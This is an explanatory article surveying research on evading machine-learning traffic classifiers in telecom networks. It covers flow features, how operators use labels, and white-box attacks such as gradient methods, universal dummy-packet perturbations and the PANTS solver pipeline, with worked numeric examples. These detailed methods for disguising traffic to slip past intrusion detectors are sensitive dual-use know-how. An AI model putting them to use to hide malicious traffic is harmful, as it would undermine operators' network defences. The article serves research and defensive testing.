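# Adversarial evasion of machine-learning traffic classifiers in telecom networks

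## What do learned traffic classifiers do in a telecom network?

A traffic classifier is a model that assigns each flow, the packets two endpoints exchange in one connection, to a class such as an application, a type of service, or simply benign or malicious. Telecom operators want these labels because their networks treat some traffic differently. Video calls suffer from delays that would go unnoticed in a file download, and attack traffic should be blocked. Many newer classifiers learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. An attacker can make a learned model err by deliberately altering its input, which researchers call evasion. Here the input is the traffic itself, so the attacker pads packets, delays them or adds new ones. The network then puts the misclassified flow in the wrong queue, sends it along the wrong path or lets it through a filter that should have blocked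 it.

### Ports, payloads and what encryption left over

Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, group packets into flows by the standard key, the 5-tuple of source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. Packets that share all five values within a certain time belong to the same flow. This time limit is configurable. Measuring equipment on a fast network typically closes a flow's record after 15 to 30 seconds without packets and splits long-lived connections every 5 to 30 minutes, so an evening of streaming can reach the model as several flows.

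The port number in that key used to be nearly enough to identify an application. It specifies which program should receive a packet, and applications mostly kept to their registered ports, so a short table could match ports to services. Then the web protocols HTTP and HTTPS came to carry almost every kind of application, often several over one connection, while other applications began to pick their ports dynamically. Lists of server addresses also became less reliable, because one cloud address may host many unrelated services.

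Operators turned to deep packet inspection, which searches the payload (the content of a packet) for patterns specific to a protocol. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, makes the payload unreadable, and TLS 1.3 also encrypts parts of the opening handshake that earlier versions left unencrypted. The name of the requested server often remains readable, but an extension called Encrypted Client Hello can hide that too. In *SoK*, a review of classifiers for encrypted traffic, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that under TLS 1.3 an encrypted payload reveals only its length.

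Packet lengths, packet directions and the gaps between packets are all quite informative. Bulk transfers and video streams fill their packets close to the maximum size, while a remote terminal session sends small packets whenever somebody types. Streaming media tends to produce evenly spaced packets, at a rate set by the codec, whereas human activity comes in bursts. Pekár and colleagues regard packet size as a steadier signal than the gaps, which also vary with queueing and congestion along the route and with the position of the measuring point.

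### One flow, from packets to label

When a subscriber makes a video call from home, a probe or router on the path copies the packets, or just their headers, and records when each one arrived. The clock's precision matters, because a clock that ticks in milliseconds records a gap of zero between two packets that arrive 100 microseconds apart. The equipment then hashes the 5-tuple to find the flow's record in a table and updates its counters.

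It uses the record to compute features, the numbers that go into the model. Suppose the call opens with four packets of 180, 1,200, 160 and 172 bytes, arriving at 0, 20, 45 and 60 milliseconds. The mean packet length is 428 bytes, the mean gap is 20 milliseconds and the longest gap is 25 milliseconds. A real system computes many more features, often separately for each direction, including sizes, timings, total volume and any protocol information still visible in the headers. There is no standard set, and research groups keep trying new ones.

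The model turns these numbers into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. In the notation of Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, if *p* is the packet sequence, φ the feature computation and *f* the model, the label is

*y* = *f*(φ(*p*)).

Applying φ discards information. Another four packets could easily have the same mean length and longest gap, and the model could not distinguish the two flows.

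Two common models for such computed features are the random forest and the multilayer perceptron. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on the result. Each tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the longest gap is above 22 milliseconds. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network that passes the features through several layers, each of which computes weighted sums and then applies a nonlinear function.

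Other classifiers skip most of the feature computation and take as input a list of packet lengths, directions and the time gaps between packets. A convolutional network slides short filters along this list to detect local patterns, such as a small request followed by a burst of full-size packets. A transformer computes how much weight to give every other packet when interpreting each one, which lets it connect packets that are far apart.

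Simple models remain competitive with more elaborate ones. *Fast Real-World Classification of ECH-Enabled Applications* (2026) reports that a lightweight random forest had almost the same accuracy as deep neural networks on short packet sequences from traffic using Encrypted Client Hello.

### What the label sets in motion

Once classified, the video call will most likely get a better queue. The usual mechanism is differentiated services (DiffServ), which the Internet Engineering Task Force introduced in 1998. A router at the edge of the operator's network sorts each packet into a class and writes a six-bit code into its header. Routers in the core only read the code and apply the matching treatment. Ordinary traffic gets best-effort delivery. Voice and similar services can get "expedited forwarding", with low delay and low loss, and many routers empty that queue before serving any other.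 This works only while the queue stays short, so operators usually limit how much traffic can enter it.

DiffServ does not specify how the edge router determines a packet's class. The sender may have already marked the packet, but the operator can ignore that mark and use a port rule, a payload pattern or a learned model instead. A wrong mark at the edge normally stays with the packet across the operator's whole network, because DiffServ was designed to keep the core routers simple.

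Operators can also use labels to choose a flow's path. Jin and Apostolaki describe an operator that sends real-time applications such as online games over a fast route with little bandwidth, and everything else over a slower route with more. Labels can also determine how much capacity a flow gets. *FastFlow* (Babaria, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mentions conferencing flows that go into a low-latency "slice" of a 5G network (a virtual network with its own resources), and video streams for which the operator guarantees bandwidth. A censor's filter uses the label to block or pass the connection. An intrusion detection system, which flags malicious traffic, uses it to raise an alarm, and some systems then drop the flow. Operators also use labels for billing, capacity planning and fault-finding, where an error doesn't affect the flow while it is running.

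### Deciding from the first few packets

Operators are pushed towards early-stage classifiers, which label a connection from its first few packets, because a priority label is of little use once the call is over. Early labelling also saves memory and processing. A large provider carries millions of flows at once, and its equipment has to store a history for every unlabelled flow and update it at line speed. Censors also need early labels so they can act before much content has been transferred. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026), a study of evasion against such classifiers, sets the window at 30 packets.

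Earlier systems classified every flow from a fixed number of packets, for instance the first 50. Babaria and colleagues argue that one number cannot suit every flow, because some applications can be identified from a handful of packets, others need more, and a lost or repeated packet shifts the whole pattern. Their classifier keeps a running summary of the packets in each flow, and after each step it either commits to a label or waits for more data. They trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to balance accuracy against the number of packets used. It can also return "unknown" for traffic unlike anything in its training data.

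They then ran it for a week on a large campus network, over 22.9 million flows. On average it needed 8.37 packets and half a second to identify the type of application, with an accuracy above 91%. Conferencing was the easiest type to identify, with 99.82% accuracy from 3 to 17 packets. The reference labels came from a commercial classification system, so these figures measure agreement with that system, which makes errors of its own.

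The short window means an attacker has less traffic to alter, but the opening of a connection is also the part that allows the least change.

### What operators actually run

A campus trial differs from use in an operator's network, about which there is little public evidence. The available evidence suggests that some telecom products use learned classification, mostly alongside payload inspection, but outsiders can seldom tell which decisions depend on it.

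The size of the research literature is a poor guide to what runs in production networks. Pekár and colleagues describe a substantial gap between published methods and production systems. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that most proposed classifiers for encrypted traffic had used some unencrypted traffic, because researchers kept reusing datasets from before 2018. High accuracy on such data is weak evidence that a model would work well on a live link today. (Their review covers models that take raw bytes from headers and payloads as input, so the criticism applies less directly to models that use packet sizes and the time gaps between packets.) Jin and Apostolaki mention in passing that AT&T and Microsoft's Azure build their own classifiers and that Cisco and Juniper supply them, but only to explain who could give a testing tool full access to a model.

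According to Enea's product page *Traffic Classification & Deep Packet Inspection*, more than 70 large operators in over 40 countries use its traffic management software, which handles traffic for more than 800 million subscribers a day. In 2026 Enea also described AI as a core capability for handling encrypted traffic. These are the vendor's own claims, and the customer count covers traffic management as a whole, of which learned classification may be a large or small part. According to Voice&Data's *Netscout expands AI for telecom networks with Omnis AI Sensor*, the network-monitoring company's 2026 product for operators is based on deep packet inspection, with machine-learning classification as an optional addition for selected data feeds.

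Operators rarely publish such details. In September 2025 the Russian operator Beeline was looking for a supplier of more advanced packet inspection that could recognise WhatsApp and Telegram calls and games such as Minecraft inside encrypted traffic. Радио Свобода's Russian-language report on the tender, *"Система": "Билайн" испытывает новую систему фильтрации трафика*, does not mention a learned model, though the task sounds suited to one. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that the US operator Verizon is rolling out a radio controller from Ericsson nationwide, after it demonstrated AI traffic steering in a live environment. This is learned control of the radio network and does not show that Verizon labels flows with a model.

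The Russian regulator Roskomnadzor spent 2.27 billion rubles, about $27 million, on a machine-learning mechanism for filtering internet traffic, according to Mediasat's *Russia starts filtering internet traffic with AI* (2026), which relays a Forbes Russia report on the agency's programme document for 2026 to 2028. The mechanism is part of the system that controls filtering equipment in Russian operators' networks. Dmitry Kuteinikov of the digital rights group RKS Global believes the model uses packet size and timing, session length and the server's hosting provider to estimate how likely a connection is to be a VPN. VPNs are encrypted tunnels that many Russians use to get around blocks.

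That would make it a flow classifier of the kind described above. But this is his inference, and Clubic's *Comment la Russie utilise l'IA pour filtrer le trafic Internet* notes that the document does not mention VPNs. Kuteinikov himself was more cautious in TechRadar's *Russia turns to AI filters to hunt down VPNs in 2.2-billion-ruble crackdown*. The tool is classified as "intelligent decision support" and has 101 users, which suggests to him that for now it helps staff decide what to block. In *Роскомнадзор внедрил ИИ в систему фильтрации интернет-трафика*, from the Russian magazine Эксперт, Leonid Konik of the analyst firm Comnews Research suggests that machine learning could instead speed up the writing of signatures for ordinary packet inspection. If either reading describes all of its use, no learned model labels live flows there yet, and a user who reshapes packets would be misleading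 a tool that analysts use in the step before filtering.

### Terms for the attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model without altering the model. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the deployed model is flawed. An operator that retrains on traffic from its own network might be exposed to both, since the attacker's flows can appear in the training data as well as in live traffic.

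In the notation from before, an evading attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a change to the packets, such that

*f*(φ(δ(*p*))) ≠ *f*(φ(*p*)),

while the flow keeps its true label and still does its original job. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could simply send some other application's traffic.

The inequality describes untargeted evasion, where any wrong label will do. In targeted evasion, which is usually harder, the attacker needs one particular label *t*, so the requirement becomes *f*(φ(δ(*p*))) = *t*. In the censorship case that Wu and colleagues study, a blocked application must be classified as a specific allowed one, and the attacker gains nothing if it is classified as another blocked one. If a model has only two classes, benign and malicious, targeted and untargeted evasion are the same.

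Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters and how it computes features, and can calculate which changes will alter the score. A black-box attacker cannot see the internals and can at most send flows and watch what happens to them, or train an imitation of the target, called a surrogate, and practise on that. Few outsiders will ever have white-box access to an operator's classifier. Jin and Apostolaki still want operators to test against white-box attackers, arguing that secrecy is a poor defence and that operators should know their worst case.

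## What can an attacker change in a flow without breaking it?

The perturbation δ changes packets, but the model receives only the features computed from them. Most methods for computing misleading inputs come from image recognition, where pixels go almost directly into the model and an attacker can alter each one without changing the others. The result is still a valid image as long as every value stays between 0 and 255. Researchers usually also cap the total change so that the picture looks the same to a person.

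*Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) points out that an attacker cannot change some flow features at all, can change others only within a valid range, and often cannot change one without changing another. Attack methods designed for images ignore these dependencies, so they can produce feature values that no real traffic would have.

### Feature vectors that no attacker can send

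The four packets from the video call arrived at 0, 20, 45 and 60 milliseconds, so the gaps between them are 20, 25 and 15 milliseconds. The model might change its label if the shortest gap were longer and the longest gap shorter. A method that treats these two numbers as independent could then raise the shortest gap to 24 milliseconds and cut the longest to 22, but no packet sequence can have a shortest gap that exceeds its longest. Jin and Apostolaki use the same contradiction as an example, and they compare working with such vectors to defending against an impossible attack.

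Sometimes the new vector matches an ordinary flow that the attacker cannot produce. Duration divided by mean gap gives the number of gaps between packets, and a flow has one more packet than it has gaps. The call lasts 60 milliseconds with a mean gap of 20 milliseconds, so it has three gaps and four packets. If the method keeps the duration and raises the mean gap to 30 milliseconds, the new vector implies two gaps and three packets, for instance at 0, 30 and 60 milliseconds. An attacker who can only add packets cannot reduce the call's four packets to three.

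Altering only the features an attacker controls doesn't guarantee a possible flow or a working attack. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) follows this rule and notes that packet counts can still come out as fractions, byte totals can disagree with mean packet lengths, and a perturbed attack may no longer work. Jin and Apostolaki consider a stricter rule, which would alter only features that don't depend on each other, but it would miss many misleading inputs that an attacker could find.

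### Feature space and packet space

Researchers call a search over these numbers a feature-space attack. In the notation from before, it looks for a vector *r* such that

*f*(φ(*p*) + *r*) ≠ *f*(φ(*p*)).

In a packet-space attack, the attacker changes the packets themselves. To turn *r* into traffic, they need a change δ for which φ(δ(*p*)) = φ(*p*) + *r*. Usually φ can't be inverted, because some feature vectors correspond to no packet sequence and others to many. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2019) describes this inverse feature-mapping problem as the main obstacle to using feature-space methods on real objects. The wider literature uses the term "problem space" because the same difficulty arises with programs and documents. Jin and Apostolaki's testing tool, PANTS, uses a constraint solver to turn *r* into traffic.

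Real changes also have side effects. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the call's mean packet length from 428 to 528 bytes, and pads the third packet by 400 bytes. The total volume then rises from 1,712 to 2,112 bytes, and the byte rate rises with it. If η stands for all such unplanned changes, the model actually receives

φ(δ(*p*)) = φ(*p*) + *r* + η.

Pierazzi and colleagues note that η follows no particular direction, so it can help the attack or spoil it.

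*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) uses this analysis to explain why feature-space success rates systematically overestimate realizable ones. That seems right for methods that ignore the ties between features. But feature-space tests can also underestimate what an attacker can do, because a small change to the packets can cause a large change in the features. Sending one dummy packet a millisecond after another packet cuts the call's shortest gap between packets from 15 milliseconds to 1. A feature-space test with a tight limit on change would exclude this flow, though the attacker could produce it with very little effort.

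A feature-space attack changes a flow's features directly, which in practice would require control of the component that computes them. Apruzzese and colleagues count this among the least realistic scenarios in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021). Yet only a few of the attacks in their survey, which runs to March 2021, altered actual traffic.

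### Realizable and semantics-preserving

A perturbed flow is realizable if a given attacker could produce its packets. The packets must obey the protocol, so TCP cannot acknowledge data before the other side has sent it, and every change must be one that attacker is able to make. *Adversarial Traffic Modifications for the Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Simidžioski, 2021) applied a gradient method from image recognition to packets without enforcing these constraints. In one result, the IP header length fell below its minimum of 20 bytes, so a receiving host would drop the packet.

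Classifiers that take a list of packet lengths and gaps as input, without further feature computation, have the same problem. Jin and Apostolaki point out that an attack on such a model can call for gaps that no congestion control algorithm would produce. (Congestion control is the set of rules by which a sender adapts its rate to the network.)

A perturbation is semantics-preserving if the flow still does its original job and keeps its true label. Suppose an attacker delays the packets of a voice call until the classifier labels it web browsing. The new sequence is realizable, because any sender can hold packets back, but the callers can no longer have a conversation. Jin and Apostolaki don't count this as a success. They express the requirement as limits on the whole flow, such as a total delay of at most 20% of its original duration. Such a limit only roughly ensures that a call stays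 usable. It permits two seconds of delay on a ten-second flow, and the callers will certainly notice if all of it falls in one place.

Changes to malicious traffic must leave the attack working. According to *PLAA* (2026), port scans and password guessing need a high packet rate, so heavy delay would defeat them. Slow denial-of-service attacks instead rely on incomplete HTTP messages, so the altered packets must still be incomplete. They must also be longer than the original content.

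Researchers often don't check whether a modified attack still works. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticizes existing work on packet-level attacks for not testing whether the malicious function survived. Simidžioski replayed modified traffic and found that most packets arrived correctly, but did not establish whether the attacks they carried still worked.

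Pierazzi and colleagues add that an altered object should look plausible to a person inspecting it and should survive any automatic clean-up before it reaches the model. For instance, a network device that reassembles fragmented packets ahead of the classifier would undo an attack that relies on fragmentation.

### Where the attacker sits

An attacker's powers depend on which machines they control. The limits in the last column are the ones researchers set for their main experiments.

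| Position | Example | Available changes | Limits in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| End host | A developer who wants an application's traffic on the operator's fast path | Pad, delay and add packets in one direction | Jin and Apostolaki: total delay up to 20% of the flow's duration, padding on up to 20% of packets, up to 20 added packets |
| Forwarding device | A compromised router | Delay packets in one direction | Jin and Apostolaki: total delay up to 20% of the flow's duration |
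| Cooperating pair at both ends of a tunnel | A proxy on the user's side and a relay beyond the censor | Pad and delay packets in both directions | Wu and colleagues: up to 30% more bytes and 50% more duration; no added, split or reordered packets |

An end host can pad its packets safely if the program at the other end discards the padding. A developer who writes both programs can easily arrange this. A router has no such arrangement with the receiver, and if it altered an encrypted packet, the receiver would detect the change. But a router can delay other people's flows, which an end host cannot.

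With a tunnel, each endpoint shapes the packets it sends, so the pair covers both directions of the conversation. The ban on added packets in the experiments of Wu and colleagues is a research choice. A relay could throw away dummy packets as easily as padding, so a real pair might well use them. Jin and Apostolaki similarly ran further tests with attackers who could split packets. Two success rates are therefore hard to compare unless the attackers had the same powers and budgets. (Attackers who falsify radio measurements alter reports instead of packets, and their limits are different again.)

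### Padding and delay only go one way

An image attacker can make a pixel lighter or darker. Packet lengths and gaps are less flexible. If packet *t* has length *s*ₜ and follows the previous packet after a gap τₜ, Wu and colleagues allow only

*s*′ₜ = *s*ₜ + Δ*s*ₜ and τ′ₜ = τₜ + Δτₜ, with Δ*s*ₜ ≥ 0, Δτₜ ≥ 0 and *s*′ₜ ≤ *M*,

where *M* is the largest packet the path can carry, often 1,500 bytes. An attacker cannot cut real content out of a packet without damaging the message, and Wu and colleagues warn that smaller payloads can change how the transport protocol behaves and expose the evasion. Nor can a packet leave before the application has produced it or, at a router, before it has arrived.

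Some disguises are therefore much easier than others. The small packets of a remote terminal session have plenty of room for padding, but padding cannot make a video stream, with its nearly full packets, resemble a terminal session. The budgets restrict the attacker further. For the four packets of the video call, they allow 513 bytes of padding in total (30% more bytes) and 30 milliseconds of delay (50% more duration). The 1,200-byte packet can take at most 300 of those bytes. The attacker also cannot change the order in which the client and server send packets, so a flow that opens with two packets from the client cannot be made to resemble one where the server answers after the first.

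An attacker with other capabilities can avoid some of these limits. One who can split packets can replace a large packet with several smaller ones, but each piece needs its own header, so the packet count and total volume rise. One who can add packets can divide a long gap. One dummy packet inside the call lowers its mean gap from 20 milliseconds to 15. Delaying a packet can also shorten the gap after it. If a router delays only the call's third packet by 10 milliseconds, the next gap shrinks from 15 milliseconds to 5, while the previous one grows from 25 to 35.

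Changing a flow helps an attacker only if it alters something the model uses. In Simidžioski's exploratory tests, adding dummy packets raised the evasion rate from 0 to 83% against a decision tree that classified whole flows. The rate stayed at 0 against a decision tree that classified packets one at a time, because the malicious packets themselves had not changed. The tests used arbitrary settings, so the figures are a poor estimate of what a planned attack would achieve.

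### What the attacker knows

Many attackers have only partial knowledge of the model. For example, an attacker who has the training data but not the model can train a surrogate on the same examples.

Attackers who can query the model may get scores or only labels, and scores are much more useful. If some padding raises the score for "online game" from 0.1 to 0.3, the attacker knows to continue in that direction, even though the label is still "file download". With labels alone, the attacker gets no such hint until the label changes. An attacker who can't query the model has to rely on general knowledge of traffic or on a surrogate model. Wu and colleagues chose this setting for NetGuise, whose attacker trains surrogates on independently collected traffic.

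For intrusion detection, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that most of this knowledge is hard to get. The model runs on well-protected machines, and the training data sits behind strict access rules or with the vendor. Alerts go to the defender's staff, so the attacker doesn't see how the model labeled the traffic. But they acknowledge that an attacker can check which packets arrive if the system blocks traffic automatically, and that a determined attacker might buy the same commercial product and experiment on it in private. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) points out that frequent probing of the live system can itself trigger alerts.

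A classifier that assigns priority probably reveals more about its decisions than one that only raises alarms, because a developer who controls both ends of a connection can change the packets and measure whether delay falls. Ordinary congestion would make the measurements noisy, but the developer can repeat the test without sending anything malicious.

An attacker can guess a detector's features more easily than its parameters, because detectors tend to use similar features. The attacker that Apruzzese and colleagues consider most realistic knows some of the features, has no training data and gets no feedback, but can alter real traffic. They cite a 2019 attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward that worked under these conditions and reduced detection from 99.9% to 70%. *Wild Networks* (2022) reports that "myopic" attacks, which it defines without reference to any specific model, degraded several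 machine-learning prototypes for 5G infrastructure.

A white-box test estimates the worst case for a given set of attacker powers, since an attacker who knows less will usually find fewer misleading flows. The true worst case may be higher than the measured attack success rate, because the search may miss misleading flows that a better method would find. The rate also doesn't measure how likely an attack is, which depends on who has a reason to try and what access they can get.

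## How are misleading flows computed when the attacker knows the model?

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. A white-box attacker can use the same mathematics to calculate how each number in the input affects the loss, then adjust the input to increase the loss while keeping the parameters fixed.

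### Following the gradient

The simplest way to do this is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It takes a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*)).

The model's input *x* is either the feature vector φ(*p*) or a list of packet lengths and gaps, and *x*′ is the altered version. *L* is the loss, θ is the model's parameters and *y* is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* has one entry for each number in *x*, giving how fast the loss rises as that number grows. The sign function keeps only whether an entry is positive, negative or zero, and ε is the distance each number moves.

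The video call from before has a mean packet length of 428 bytes, a mean gap of 20 milliseconds and a longest gap of 25 milliseconds. Models usually work with rescaled features, so this example divides the length by 1,500 bytes and the gaps by 100 milliseconds. If the gradient entries are −0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and ε = 0.05, the method lowers the first rescaled feature by 0.05 and raises the other two by 0.05 each. In the original units, the new values are 353 bytes, 25 milliseconds and 30 milliseconds. An attacker who can only pad and delay packets could produce the longer gaps but not the shorter packets.

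The step moves every feature by the full ε, even though the mean length affects the loss six times as strongly as the mean gap. This is because ε limits each feature separately, so moving one feature less would not let another move further. If the loss were linear, this step would raise it by 0.05 × (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.05, the largest increase possible within the limit. But a neural network's loss is not linear, so the gradient at the starting point predicts the loss less accurately the further the input moves.

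Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several shorter steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ᵗ, *y*))), starting from *x*⁰ = *x*.

*x*ᵗ is the input after *t* steps and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any input that has left the permitted region back to the nearest permitted point. The region usually contains every input whose features all lie within ε of their original values, in which case the projection clips each feature to that range. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, a feature whose gradient keeps the same sign has moved 0.02 after one step and 0.04 after two, and stops at 0.05 on the third. If the sign changes, the feature moves in the opposite direction. For targeted evasion, the attacker replaces *y* with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to reduce the loss for that label.

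Much of the work on traffic uses one of three other methods. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum* (Usama, Qadir and colleagues, 2019) credits it with breaking a defence that hid the gradient. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that produces any wrong label. *Evaluating Resilience of Encrypted Traffic Classification against Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Maarouf, Sattar and Matrawy, 2021) explains that it uses geometry to direct the search. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs on slightly different inputs. Jin and Apostolaki note that it therefore also works on random forests, whose threshold tests provide no useful gradient.

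### First results on traffic

In 2018 Verma and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack on a fully connected neural network that identified types of traffic from the sizes of packets and the gaps between them. In *Adversarial Network Traffic* (2020), Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili describe this as one of the few earlier attacks of its kind, but object that Verma and colleagues did not discuss how much extra traffic the changes would create.

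A year later Usama and colleagues attacked a support vector machine (an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between classes) and a neural network with four layers of 100 neurons. Both models sorted flows into ten classes, including web, mail and games. The data were 377,526 flows from a collection that Moore and Zuev described in 2005. Usama and colleagues used statistics instead of a gradient to find the features that best distinguish one class from another, then shifted a mail flow's values for those features towards those of other traffic. The support vector machine's accuracy on mail fell from 85% to about 24%, and the neural network's from 96% to 11%.

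These figures presumably cover only the altered flows. The test set contained 5,700 mail flows, of which Usama and colleagues altered 700. Even if the neural network had misclassified all 700, its accuracy on the whole class would have stayed above 80%.

They also tried the method on NSL-KDD, a standard dataset for intrusion detection, and changed 2 of 118 features, with a perturbation smaller than 0.01. The support vector machine then recognised less than 1% of the altered denial-of-service traffic, and the neural network's accuracy dropped by 70.7%. A limit on feature values can't guarantee that the altered traffic still does its damage, although that was the purpose of the 0.01 limit.

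In 2021, Maarouf and colleagues ran PGD, DeepFool and ZOO from a public software library against five models: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which labels a flow by the most similar known examples) and three kinds of neural network. They used two datasets. ISCX VPN-NonVPN had 14 classes of encrypted traffic, half of them recorded through a VPN, and NIMS had six kinds of traffic over SSH, the protocol for encrypted remote logins. All three attacks substantially reduced accuracy. On average, the neural networks were more robust than the two simpler models against PGD and ZOO. DeepFool did the most damage, and on the SSH data it harmed the neural networks more than the simpler models.

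That ranking is a poor basis for choosing a classifier. All five models used the same five features, namely the flow's duration and the mean and longest gap between packets in each direction. These features depend on one another, but the standard attacks ignore this, so a model that did well in this test may have resisted flows that nobody could send.

### One perturbation for many flows

PGD computes a new perturbation for each flow and needs the whole flow to do so. An attacker who is on a voice call doesn't have the whole flow, because the later packets don't exist yet and the other party will produce half of them. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues avoided this problem with universal perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had developed for images. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that misleads the model on most inputs. The attacker computes it in advance from recorded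 flows and inserts it into new ones as they go out.

To compute the perturbation ξ for a class such as voice calls, the attacker starts from arbitrary values, inserts them into a batch of recorded calls and updates them by

ξ ← clip(ξ + α · ∇_ξ *L*(θ, *B*(ξ), *y*)).

*B*(ξ) is the batch with ξ inserted, *y* is its correct label and α again controls the step size. The gradient is now taken with respect to ξ alone, so the original packets never change. Clipping keeps the values within the range a packet can have. Each update uses a different random batch, and after a thousand or more updates, values that help with many calls have mostly replaced those that help with only a few.

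Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks that sorted traffic into chat, email, file transfer, streaming, torrents and voice calls. They computed the perturbations on one part of the dataset and used another part to measure recall, the share of a class that the model labels correctly.

The first attack, AdvPad, targets models that classify each packet from its bytes. It adds crafted bytes to the start or end of the payload. The model was much more sensitive to bytes added at the start, probably because most protocols put structured information there. With packets 10% longer, recall fell below 25% for every class. The model also used the packet's transport header, and choosing random port numbers, which adds no bytes, considerably reduced recall for chat, email and streaming. Some of the model's accuracy therefore came from port numbers, which learned classifiers were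 meant to make unnecessary.

AdvPay adds one dummy packet after the client's first packet to mislead models that take the bytes of a flow's first ten packets as input. When the model also used transport headers, a crafted payload of 500 bytes was enough to push recall below 4% for every class. Without the headers, the attack needed up to 1,000 bytes for most classes and 1,400 for torrents. In an encrypted connection, the attacker would have to add the crafted bytes after encryption, because encrypting them would scramble their pattern.

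The third attack, AdvBurst, is the most relevant to classifiers in telecom networks that use packet sizes and timing. It appends dummy packets to a burst, a run of consecutive packets in one direction, and chooses their sizes or time gaps. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues consider this attack the hardest to detect because the dummy packets can contain anything. When the model used packet sizes, five dummy packets reduced recall to below 12% for chat, email and torrents. When it used time gaps, seven reduced recall to below 17% for chat, torrents and voice calls.

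But dummy packets with random sizes also did very well against the same three classes in the size test, and for gaps, crafted packets were only slightly better than random ones in most classes. So a good part of the damage came from inserting any packets at all, and the precise calculation added less than these figures suggest, although crafted sizes worked much better than random ones for file transfer, streaming and voice calls. The number of dummy packets also matters. Against the timing model, recall for streaming fell until the seventh dummy packet and then rose again, probably because long bursts from the server are typical of streaming and the attack had begun to imitate them.

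The flow experiments were small, with about 80 test flows each for email and torrents, but the perturbations carried over to other models. Seven dummy packets computed on a convolutional network cut the overall accuracy of a different kind of neural network from 68% to 31% when it used packet sizes, and from 70% to 31% when it used gaps.

### From a feature vector back to packets

An attacker can easily send a dummy packet of a chosen size if the model takes packet sizes directly. If the model uses computed features, the attacker has to find packets that produce the desired values. PANTS, a testing tool that Jin and Apostolaki presented at USENIX Security in 2025, tries to find several different misleading flows for each original flow because operators can also retrain their classifiers on them.

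PANTS first computes the features of a recorded flow and runs PGD on them, or ZOO if no gradient is available. The result doesn't have to stay close to the original features, because the attacker's limits apply to packets and are enforced in a later step. The output is a feature vector that misleads the model but may not correspond to any possible flow.

A flow can mislead the model without matching this vector completely, so PANTS next ranks the features by importance. It puts them all on a common scale and orders them by how far PGD moved them, on the assumption that PGD moves the important ones furthest. This is a rough rule because, in the formula above, a feature with a weak effect moves just as far as one with a strong effect, provided the sign of its gradient stays the same.

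PANTS then uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions or reports that none exist. It gives the solver the definitions of the features, the changes the attacker can make and the limits that keep the flow usable, then adds PGD's value for the top-ranked feature as a further condition. If the solver finds a flow that meets all the conditions, PANTS keeps the new one. Otherwise, it drops it. PANTS repeats this step for each feature down the ranking, always keeping the attacker's limits in place.

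It stops after trying a set number of features, by default about half of them. Trying more features produces more varied flows but takes longer, and beyond a certain number it hardly raises the success rate.

A flow that matches only some of PGD's values may not mislead the model, so PANTS ends by checking every flow the solver found. It computes the flow's features, runs the classifier on them and keeps the flow if the label is wrong.

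### A three-packet example

Jin and Apostolaki explain the solver's conditions with a flow of three packets, in which the client sends the first and third and the server sends the second. With invented numbers, let the packets be 200, 1,000 and 300 bytes long, with gaps of 10, 40 and 50 milliseconds before them. (Their example also counts a gap before the first packet, so there are three gaps and the flow lasts 100 milliseconds.)

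The attacker controls the client and can add *b*₁ and *b*₃ bytes to its two packets, and *d*₁ and *d*₃ milliseconds to the gaps before them. Some conditions always hold:

- *b*₁, *b*₃, *d*₁ and *d*₃ are all at least 0
- 200 + *b*₁ ≤ 1,500 and 300 + *b*₃ ≤ 1,500
- *d*₁ + *d*₃ ≤ 0.2 × 100 = 20

The second line is the maximum packet size and the third is the 20% limit on delay. Suppose PGD has raised three features, listed here in ranked order: the mean length from 500 to 800 bytes, the mean gap from 33.3 to 42 milliseconds and the longest gap from 50 to 65 milliseconds.

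PANTS begins with the mean length:

(200 + *b*₁ + 1,000 + 300 + *b*₃) / 3 = 800.

This requires 900 bytes of padding in total. The solver can add 400 bytes to the first packet and 500 to the third, making them 600 and 800 bytes long. If PGD had set the mean length to 1,400 bytes, there would be no solution, because two packets of 1,500 bytes and one of 1,000 have a mean of only 1,333.

The mean gap comes next:

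(10 + *d*₁ + 40 + 50 + *d*₃) / 3 = 42.

The added delays would have to total 26 milliseconds, but the limit is 20. The solver finds no solution, and PANTS drops this condition.

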